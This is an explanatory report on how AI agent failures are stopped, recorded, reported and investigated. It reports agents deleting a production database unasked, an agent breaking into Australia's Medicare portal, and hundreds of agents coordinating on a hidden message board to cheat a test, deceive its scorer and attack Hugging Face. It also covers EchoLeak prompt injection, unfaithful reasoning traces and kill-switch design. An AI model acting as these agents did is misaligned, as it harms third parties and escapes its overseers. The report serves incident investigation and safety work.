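On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for making the stop itself faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the jobs using models across the company's research infrastructure, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how a job gets permission to run:

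1. A researcher prepares a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. If a model will act as an agent in it, the researcher must link the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. The job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
3. Each time the code needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
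4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if it may not.

An engineer or a monitoring system stops the job by sending its ID to Control Room. Every inference engine then refuses requests from that job, while other jobs continue normally. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write their own job code and change it often, whereas all requests for output pass through a few uniform systems. A bug in an experiment's code should therefore not prevent anyone from stopping the experiment.

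The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition of the 35 seconds as the maximum time from when Control Room receives the instruction to stop until "further progress is no longer possible". The delay comes from a caching layer, which stores recent answers so that the service can handle the volume of requests. An engine may therefore keep using a stored permission for a short time after somebody has stopped the job. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

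CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that this figure leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. In the September incident, even a perfect Control Room would have had to wait up to fifteen minutes for the alert. If staff had then used the full half hour to verify it, the agent would have continued for about 46 minutes in total. According to Clubic, OpenAI lets its monitor, which is itself a model, stop a run without waiting for a human if the case is serious enough, and this can shorten the delay. It presumably also interrupts some harmless research, but OpenAI has not published how often false alarms have led to a stop.

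If Control Room itself fails, the engines deny all requests until it recovers. This "fail-closed" design means that an attacker cannot free an agent by disabling the service, although doing so could halt research. When OpenAI announced the system, this rule covered research on its most advanced models, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also searches continually for models started outside the system.

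Control Room cuts off the model, but CIOL notes that the research process may keep running after it loses authorisation. A script that the agent has already started might therefore continue, and any credentials the agent holds would still need revoking. Control Room also does not cover ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI's customers use, which have separate shutdown mechanisms. According to Clubic, no independent body has published a test of the 35-second limit that OpenAI claims.

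### Nine seconds against thirty-five

A stop prevents harm only if detection, decision and enforcement together take less time than the harm does. The table applies this to three failures. One column assumes somebody orders a stop the moment the failure begins and the stop takes the full 35 seconds. The other adds five minutes for a person to look at the alert.

| Failure | Time it took | Stop ordered at once | Stop ordered after five minutes |
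|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | 9 seconds | 26 seconds too late | 5 minutes 26 seconds too late |
| Claude Code's deletion of 48,000 files | Just over 100 seconds | Saves roughly 31,000 files | Saves none |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Prevents nearly all of it | Prevents nearly all of it |

The figure for the 48,000 files assumes a steady rate of about 480 files a second, and small delays change it a lot. If monitoring software needed one minute to raise the alarm, the agent would run for 95 seconds and stopping it would save only about 2,400 files.

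If anything, the table overstates how much a faster stop would have helped PocketOS. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's servers then carried out the deletion. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would not have helped once the request had arrived, because the agent had nothing left to do. A faster kill switch helps against long attacks and repeated errors, but harm that takes one command has to be prevented beforehand or made reversible.

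### Railway's recoverable deletion

In the week of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to its API, so customers can now cancel a deletion made through either. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting backups as well. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes the endpoint the agent used as an older one that lacked the safety check of newer tools. A delay is of little use unless it applies to every way an agent can perform the action.

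People benefit from the delay too. The customer in *Postgress volume lost* had simply picked the wrong volume.

The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane asked for help within ten minutes, but a company that shuts for the weekend could have missed the deadline. Railway reduces this risk by emailing the customer a link to restore the volume.

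Delayed deletion can also confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a Railway customer reported that deletions were failing, because volumes still appeared in the list after the system had confirmed their deletion. The volumes were still within the 48-hour delay, and the customer had kept repeating the command. An agent could make the same mistake and then try something more drastic. The customer suggested mentioning the waiting period in the confirmation, which would be easy to add and would help both people and agents.

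Another customer, in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, could not restart a service because a deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. The customer reasonably asked for a way to force the deletion. But if the same token allowed both ordinary and forced deletion, an agent that ran out of space could skip the delay, so forced deletion would need separate approval that the agent could not give itself.

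A delay on deletion also doesn't protect against other kinds of damage. If an agent overwrites every booking with the wrong date, the volume is still there, but the owner needs an earlier backup to restore the correct dates. If an agent emails a customer's password to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure, and the deployer can only change the password and tell the customer quickly.

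## Keeping the evidence and reporting the failure

Repairing the damage can destroy evidence, as can killing the agent's process. For example, restoring a database may overwrite the damaged one. Whoever is in charge should copy the records before the repair begins or, if the repair cannot wait, have a colleague copy them during it. Other companies will hold some of the records and may delete them on a schedule.

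### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the useful evidence into three kinds. Activity logs record what went into and came out of each part of the agent. System documentation and access cover how the developer built the agent and the means to run it again. Tool information covers the services the agent acted on. The table applies these to PocketOS and adds approvals. Its last column is an inference from each company's role in the case.

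| Kind | Evidence | What it can prove | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | System prompt and project rules | Which rules the agent received, and their exact words | Anysphere, PocketOS |
| Activity log | User's prompts | Whether anybody asked for the harmful action | PocketOS, Anysphere |
| Activity log | Tool calls and replies, with times | What the agent did, and what information it had before each step | Anysphere, Railway |
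| Activity log | Written reasoning trace | What plans and assumptions the model wrote down before acting | Anthropic, Anysphere |
| Activity log | Approvals | Who authorised an action, and what the request told them | Anysphere |
| System | Model version and settings | Which model ran, and under what conditions to repeat the event | Anysphere, Anthropic |
| System | Change logs | Whether a developer had recently altered the model or the software around it | Anthropic, Anysphere |
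| Tool | Credentials in force | What the agent could technically do, and how it got access | PocketOS, Railway |
| Tool | State of the service before and after | How much damage the action did | Railway |

These records could settle some of the disputes about PocketOS. Crane's prompts would show whether he had told the agent to clean up unused resources, as one press report claimed. A log of the agent opening the file that contained the token would show that it found the token on its own. An investigator would need Railway's documentation as it stood in April 2026 to learn whether PocketOS could have created a token with narrower permissions. Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to archived copies of such pages for this reason.

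Investigators need the model's version and settings mainly to reproduce the event. Because a model's output is partly random, they may have to run the same situation many times on the same version to learn how often the failure occurs.

### How long the records last

Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. If that default applied to the PocketOS agent, the records of 24 April would have expired on 24 May. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so a full investigation may be impossible.

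Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when somebody needs to investigate. They would also keep logs longer when a failure is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. A deployer's providers may not know that something went wrong, so it should write to each of them on the first day and ask them to preserve the records. The deployer should also export the conversation before asking the agent any questions, so that the original stays separate from the agent's later output.

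### Privacy, trade secrets and public databases

When Crane published the agent's command, he replaced the token in it with a placeholder. Logs can also contain customers' names, medical questions and private emails. Ezell and colleagues propose putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the full one for investigators. But redaction has limits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymous data.

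Developers also have secrets, such as the code around the model. An investigator could examine these on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface. British and American government institutes set a precedent for outside access when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. It is harder to address a company's fear that a frank internal report will help somebody sue it. If that fear stops the company from keeping logs, a court cannot recover them later by ordering disclosure.

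Public incident databases therefore lack most of the evidence in the table. They rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and companies rarely volunteer a reasoning trace. One of the AI Incident Database's reports on PocketOS reprints Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which includes no settings or full transcript. The article dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. It also describes the agent's rule as a ban on all destructive commands without approval, although the rule the agent quoted was about git. These databases are useful for counting similar accidents, but an investigator relying on one could easily get the cause of a particular accident wrong.

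### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

The PocketOS agent's confession was detailed and contrite, and the press quoted it widely. But the model generated it only after the deletion, in reply to Crane's question. A model replies by generating text that fits the conversation so far. Here the conversation would have included the agent's rules, the record of its command, and a question that presupposed it had done something that needed explaining. The model could generate a fitting reply without retrieving whatever had produced the command.

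As Crane reproduces it, the reply opens by quoting a capitalised, profane order never to guess, and continues "that's exactly what I did". The order must have come from text the model already had, either its rules or Crane's own messages. Since the accusation was in the conversation before the model confessed, a model that had deleted the volume for a quite different reason could have written the same reply.

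An investigator can still use the reply as a list of things to check. The agent said it had not read Railway's documentation, and the tool log would show whether it had opened those pages. It said nobody had asked for a deletion, which the prompts would confirm. But it also said it "guessed", which is a claim about the cause. No record of its actions can confirm that, though the reasoning trace from before the command might. If the question of which environments shared the volume never came up in that trace, the agent may not have guessed at all.

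Training can make confessions even less reliable. Ezell and colleagues note that users may reward agreeable answers even when they are incorrect, which encourages sycophancy. An angry user may find an apology agreeable. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent tells its user "You're right to be angry" and blames its own "carelessness". This is a good apology, but it does little to explain what caused the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advised readers to be skeptical of the details, since some came from the chatbot.

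An investigator can easily test an agent's confession by giving several fresh copies of the agent the same transcript, with the final question worded neutrally for some and as an accusation for others. If the explanation changes with the question, it is very weak evidence of what caused the failure. She can also edit the transcript to show a colleague's script deleting the volume. If the agent still confesses, it would probably have confessed whatever the transcript showed.

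OpenAI has tried to train models to give better accounts of their answers. In *How confessions can keep language models honest*, it describes using a system message to request a report after the model's answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. OpenAI argues that honesty is easier to reward in such a report, because checking one admitted fault takes less work than finding every fault in the original answer. According to Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025), the model confessed in 89.7% of cases in the hacking tests, and hidden failures averaged 4.4% across all categories.

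These results are encouraging, but they come from a model trained to confess, in tests where researchers could check the answer. The PocketOS reply came from a different developer's model in an ordinary conversation. The tests also measure whether a model reports breaking an instruction, which is easier to establish than why it broke it.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace is better evidence than a confession because the model writes it before acting. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace clearly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But a trace can leave out what actually influenced the model.

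Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces reveal what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, or the answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a wrong but hinted answer. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

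These were older models answering exam questions, so the rates may not carry over to a current agent working on a database. If they do, the lack of any mention of an influence in a trace is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden instruction on a web page influenced an agent. If influenced agents mention the instruction 25% of the time and others never do, a trace that omits it lowers that probability only to about 43% (0.375 ÷ 0.875). A trace that mentions the instruction is much stronger evidence that it influenced the agent.

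Developers can make this problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment showing that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its traces during training.

### Who must report, and by when

Sidhu and colleagues compare the legal definitions of a reportable incident in the European Union, California and New York. The table combines these definitions with the deadlines in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models and New York's 72-hour limit, which Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025.

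| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (providers of high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
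| EU code of practice (signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 (frontier developers) | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
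| New York's RAISE Act (large frontier developers) | California's definition | 72 hours | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services |

Two of the four are not yet fully in effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so providers probably will not have to report under it before those dates. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

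Even if all four had been in effect, probably none would have required a report about PocketOS. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, nobody was hurt, and Railway recovered the data. Most of the triggers also require that harm has already occurred. If Railway's API had delayed deletions in April as it does now, the agent could have made the same mistake and Crane could have cancelled the deletion. Investigators could have learned as much from that near miss, but Sidhu and colleagues find that AI, unlike established high-risk fields, has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses.

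### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and researchers use its statistics portal to look up aggregate figures. In June 2026 OpenAI gave a question about medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. When the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent broke in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what happened next. It puts the breach at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. An investigator combining logs from two countries needs the time zone of every entry.

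In a review of billions of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the review would have found no record of the breach.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify anyone in Australia. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, after criticism of an earlier breakout that it had not reported. Five days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

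OpenAI emailed its notice of the breach to a public mailbox for security tips at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff first noticed it at 2.12 pm the next day. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

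The known damage was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But anyone could have exploited the weakness, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before the people who could fix it found out. The delay also damaged trust. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

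OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as concluding that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The European Commission's reporting template already allows for this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the first report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and a later one gives the definitive cause.

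If Australia had required companies to report a breach within 15 days of discovering it, OpenAI would have had until 27 August. A 72-hour rule would have given it until 15 August. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, so a reporting deadline would have depended on the company searching its own logs.

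## Finding the cause of the failure

Once the records are safe, an investigator can ask why the agent did what it did. There are usually several causes. At PocketOS they include the failed login, the agent's decision to fix it alone, a token with more permissions than it needed, and the API's lack of a delay. If any one of these had been different, Crane would probably have kept his database.

A different company could have addressed each cause. Anysphere could have made Cursor stop for approval, PocketOS could have kept the token elsewhere, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. An investigator who stops at the first cause she finds will probably miss some of the possible fixes.

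### Causes inside and around the agent

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, and stay the same from one task to the next. *Contextual factors* are specific to a task and its surroundings. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent carried out the task. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which then lead to harm.

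An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, by sending an email with hidden instructions that led the agent to reveal private data. The system factor was that the software around the model failed to filter out the instructions. The contextual factor was that the agent had access to an inbox that strangers could write to. The cognitive factor was that the model either failed to distinguish the instructions from a trusted request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. Public information does not show which error it was, and the two might need different repairs.

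The table applies every subtype to PocketOS and labels each cause "known" or "potential", following a classification scheme that Sidhu and colleagues describe. The labels are judgements based on the public accounts.

| Group | Subtype | How it can contribute | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback | The data are false, poisoned or incomplete, or the feedback rewards the wrong goal | Potential: feedback may have favoured finishing a task over stopping to ask |
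| System | Learning methods | Training reinforces bad behaviour, or makes the model forget something important | Potential: no public evidence either way |
| System | System prompt | The standing instructions leave gaps or encourage bad behaviour | Potential: the rule that the agent quoted covered git, not storage volumes |
| System | Scaffolding (the surrounding software) | It fails to filter an input or block an action | Known: nothing in it stopped the command |
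| Context | Task definition | The request is vague, conflicts with other instructions or allows too few resources | Potential: nobody has published the request |
| Context | Tools | They are unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task requires | Known: the token allowed deletion, and the API deleted at once |
| Context | Information | It is missing, unclear, false or planted by an attacker | Potential: the agent may have had nothing that showed which environment used the volume |
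| Cognitive | Observation | The agent overlooks something relevant or attends to the wrong thing | Potential: it may have overlooked such information |
| Cognitive | Understanding | It draws a conclusion from too little evidence or a false assumption | Potential: it later said it had assumed that only staging would be affected |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | It misjudges what the user wants or considers too few alternatives | Known: it chose deletion when it could have asked |
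| Cognitive | Action execution | It carries out its plan incorrectly or ignores error messages | None apparent: the command did what such commands do |

Most of the system factors remain "potential" because outsiders cannot examine the training. Developers can also struggle to identify them. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, might have caused the problem in combination.

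The cognitive labels describe an agent's behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues say they do not assume a human-like mind behind it. The labels are still useful for choosing a repair. A clearer name for the volume might have stopped the PocketOS agent if it misunderstood which environment used the volume, but would not have helped if it knew and deleted the volume anyway.

Some causes fit more than one row. For example, a missing rule about storage volumes is a gap in the system prompt if Anysphere should have supplied it, and a gap in the task definition if PocketOS should have. Ezell and colleagues recommend choosing the category that best helps identify a repair. That is sensible as long as the investigator remembers that each company may prefer the category that makes someone else responsible for the repair.

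### The organisations behind the agent

None of the three groups explains why a company had such a powerful token in an ordinary file. For this, an investigator can turn to the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use to look beyond a pilot's mistake. It has four levels:

- **Unsafe acts** are the errors closest to the accident. At PocketOS this was the deletion.
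- **Preconditions** are the circumstances that made the act more likely, such as the failed login and the token within the agent's reach.
- **Unsafe supervision** includes planning an operation badly or leaving a known problem uncorrected. Nobody had arranged for a person to approve destructive commands.
- **Organisational influences** are the policies, priorities and processes of the organisation. PocketOS apparently had no process for checking what its tokens could do, and Railway had protected its dashboard better than its API.

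An article on Mondaq, a site for professional and legal commentary, concentrates on the upper levels and attributes the loss to four failures of governance: excessive permissions, no confirmation step, backups stored with the live data and no human approval. The article is right that security specialists knew about all four long before AI agents existed, but it wrongly describes the deletion as a "single unauthenticated command". That error suggests the wrong fix, because Railway's API did check the token and stricter checking of the same kind would not have helped.

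HFACS suits an airline, where one organisation trains, schedules and supervises the pilot. PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway each controlled part of the situation, but none supervised the whole. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's approach in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) suits this situation better. She treats accidents as failures of control. Anyone or anything that controls a process acts on a model of it, and an accident can happen when that model is wrong, even if every component works as designed.

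Three such models seem to have been wrong at PocketOS. The agent, by its own unreliable account, assumed that the volume belonged only to staging. Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes. Railway built its API for deployment scripts, whose authors normally know what they are deleting. Abdelwahab admits that agents are stretching the assumptions behind it. So an investigator who looked only for a broken part could examine all four companies' products without finding one.

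### Replaying the failure

Possible causes are hypotheses, and an investigator can test many of them by running the agent again in the same situation and changing one thing at a time. This method is called counterfactual replay.

1. Restore the recorded situation in a sealed copy, with the same model version, settings, instructions, files and tools. Replace live services with imitations that record commands without affecting anything outside.
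2. Choose a starting point shortly before the first doubtful action. Decide in advance what will count as an attempt and what will count as harm.
3. Run the agent many times without changing anything, and record how often it fails. If it never does, either the failure is rare or the copy lacks something important. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.
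4. Change one factor and run the agent the same number of times.
5. Compare the two rates, allowing for chance.
6. Undo the change and test the next factor. Then test combinations, because some factors may matter only together.

Suppose an investigator rebuilds a case like PocketOS and runs it 100 times in each of four conditions. The clearer instruction tells the agent never to delete storage and to ask for help if a login fails. The narrower token can only be used to change web domains. The numbers in this example are invented.

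| Condition | Runs with an attempted deletion | Runs in which the database was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 40 | 40 |
| Clearer instruction | 8 | 8 |
| Narrower token | 41 | 0 |
| Both changes | 7 | 0 |

The clearer instruction reduces the rate of attempts by 32 percentage points. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error for this difference is about 11 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The narrower token appears to leave the rate unchanged, but the margin of error there is about 14 points. A small effect could still exist, and the investigator would need more runs to detect one.

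The zero in the narrower token's row does not depend on luck in the same way, because the server refuses the command every time. The investigator can confirm this by reading the server's permission rules. She should still let each run continue after the refusal, because the agent might look for another token.

### The attempt and the damage

In this example, the unclear instruction helps cause the attempt to delete the database, and the broad token helps turn that attempt into damage. With a narrower token, the agent still tries to delete the database in 41 runs out of 100, so the losses will return if somebody later connects it to a system with weaker permissions. Counting only lost databases would hide this, because both changes reduce that count and narrowing the token looks like a complete solution.

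If a company corrects only the instruction, the agent attempts the deletion less often, but nothing limits the damage when it does. In 1,000 similar situations, the company could expect to lose about 80 databases.

Like the narrower token, Railway's new 48-hour delay limits the damage but probably doesn't change how often agents attempt deletions. A third kind of cause affects how long the damage lasts. The apparent loss of the backups prolonged the disruption at PocketOS but had nothing to do with why the agent attempted the deletion.

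### When a replay misleads

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is running in a copy of the original environment. Imitation services with implausible names, or a storage account with only one volume, could reveal this. The investigator would then be measuring how the agent behaves in tests rather than in real use.

She may also change more than she intended, because a clearer instruction is usually longer than the old one and mentions deletion, which the old one may not have done. As a control, she could test an extra instruction of the same length about something irrelevant. If attempts fall just as much, the wording about storage did not cause the improvement.

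Sometimes a failure has two possible causes, and either is enough to produce it. If two files each contain a powerful token, restricting one token's permissions may not prevent the failure, because the agent can use the other. An investigator who tested each token separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so she has to restrict both at the same time.

The results also depend on where she starts the replay. If she starts after the agent has written a plan to delete the volume, nearly every run may end in deletion, and no change to the earlier instructions will seem to help. If she starts much earlier, few runs may reach the failed login. Trying several starting points can show her where the failure rate jumps.

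The 40% failure rate in the replay applies only to situations with a failed login and a powerful token nearby, which may be rare. The replay identifies causes, but estimating the agent's overall risk also requires knowing how often those situations arise.

### Automated diagnosis

Reading the logs takes a long time, particularly if several agents worked together, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Most of the systems came from an algorithm that assembles a team for each task, but the benchmark also includes Magentic-One, a mature, hand-designed system. In each case, the agents had failed to answer a real-world question.

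The benchmark defines a step in a failed run as a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have made the run succeed. If there are several such steps, the benchmark treats the earliest as the cause. For agents that behave partly at random, it would be more accurate to measure how much the correction lowers the chance of failure, as a replay does.

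Three experts annotated the failures by studying the logs and discussing the difficult cases. This took them about 84 hours for 184 failures, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers, so the answers that the benchmark treats as correct are partly a matter of judgement.

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods. In the first, a model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly predicted which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Binary search cannot recover from a wrong prediction. A log of 128 steps requires seven predictions, and if each were right 80% of the time, all seven would be right only 21% of the time.

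The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. On the hand-designed system, the best accuracy for naming the step was only 8.77%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it is easier to identify the agent responsible for a failure than the step, because one agent may act many times in a log. If two agents take turns for 40 steps, a random guess has a 1 in 2 chance of picking the right agent and a 1 in 40 chance of picking the right step. Identifying the step is also more useful. The public accounts of the PocketOS incident mention only one agent, so identifying that agent would have given an investigator no new information.

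Newer methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 50.0% in identifying the step. Its method, DuoTrace, removes irrelevant details from the log before a model judges it, and improved all six diagnostic methods it was combined with. These results may not be comparable with those from 2025, and some of the progress may come from better models. Half of the answers about the step were still wrong, so an investigator should treat them as suggestions about where to start reading the log.

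Long logs are a particular concern because the mistake may be far from the visible failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads through later steps, and claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When. It reports that the method stays relatively accurate on logs of up to 130 steps. But each of the six length groups it compares has only 9 to 11 logs, so one log changes a group's score by about ten percentage points.

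Other researchers classify failures instead of locating them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. The first covers flaws in system design, such as an agent not recognizing when to stop. The second covers poor coordination, such as one agent withholding information that another needs. The third covers faulty verification, such as a check that passes a wrong answer. One mode, failing to ask for clarification, also fits the PocketOS agent, although it apparently worked alone.

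Who&When and MAST both concern the agents and the system that connects them. A tool that looks for the decisive step in a log might identify the PocketOS agent's decision to delete the volume. It could not identify the overly powerful token or the lack of a delay in Railway's API, because neither is a step the agent took. Automated diagnosis is therefore more likely to explain why an agent attempted a harmful action than why the attempt caused damage.

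### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside investigation of a failure by agents so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

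They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They also had a copy of the "message board" that the agents had improvised inside a shared software repository. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for some 30% to 40% of the programs. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained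 the answers, so they set out to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The belief was false. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. This misunderstanding seems to have contributed to an attack on another company, although correcting it would only have made the cheating easier.

METR found strong evidence that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this is an error of decision-making, and clearer wording about the limits of the test might not have prevented it. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

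The failure also had organisational causes. Agents were leaving each other messages in the repository by 26 June. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused some evaluations while it dealt with a weakness that had given agents administrator access. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages, and it approved a restart the next day. The agents were communicating again by 8 July, because they needed only ordinary permissions. METR's report does not explain why this channel stayed open, because its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

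METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive in about 60. These counts are uncertain evidence of motive, because METR did not have time to check the classifications closely and a reasoning trace can leave out what influenced a model.

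The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR reports that they made mistakes which the investigators missed for some time, and that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no specific instance of its analysis agents lying, but could not rule it out. People could not have done the same work in six days, because the transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments.

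METR also could not replay the attack with the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. With access, investigators could have given some agents only solvable tasks and others the original mixture, then compared how often each group tried to cheat. They could also have told a third group how the scorer really worked. The impossible tasks and the false belief about the scorer are well-supported explanations, but without such experiments, nobody has measured how much either contributed.

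The investigation also did not cover how training produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by the findings. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong,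 called the terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in American plane crash investigations.

Insurers could also improve investigations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. A company making a claim would then have a financial reason to find out what went wrong.

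## Deciding who is morally responsible

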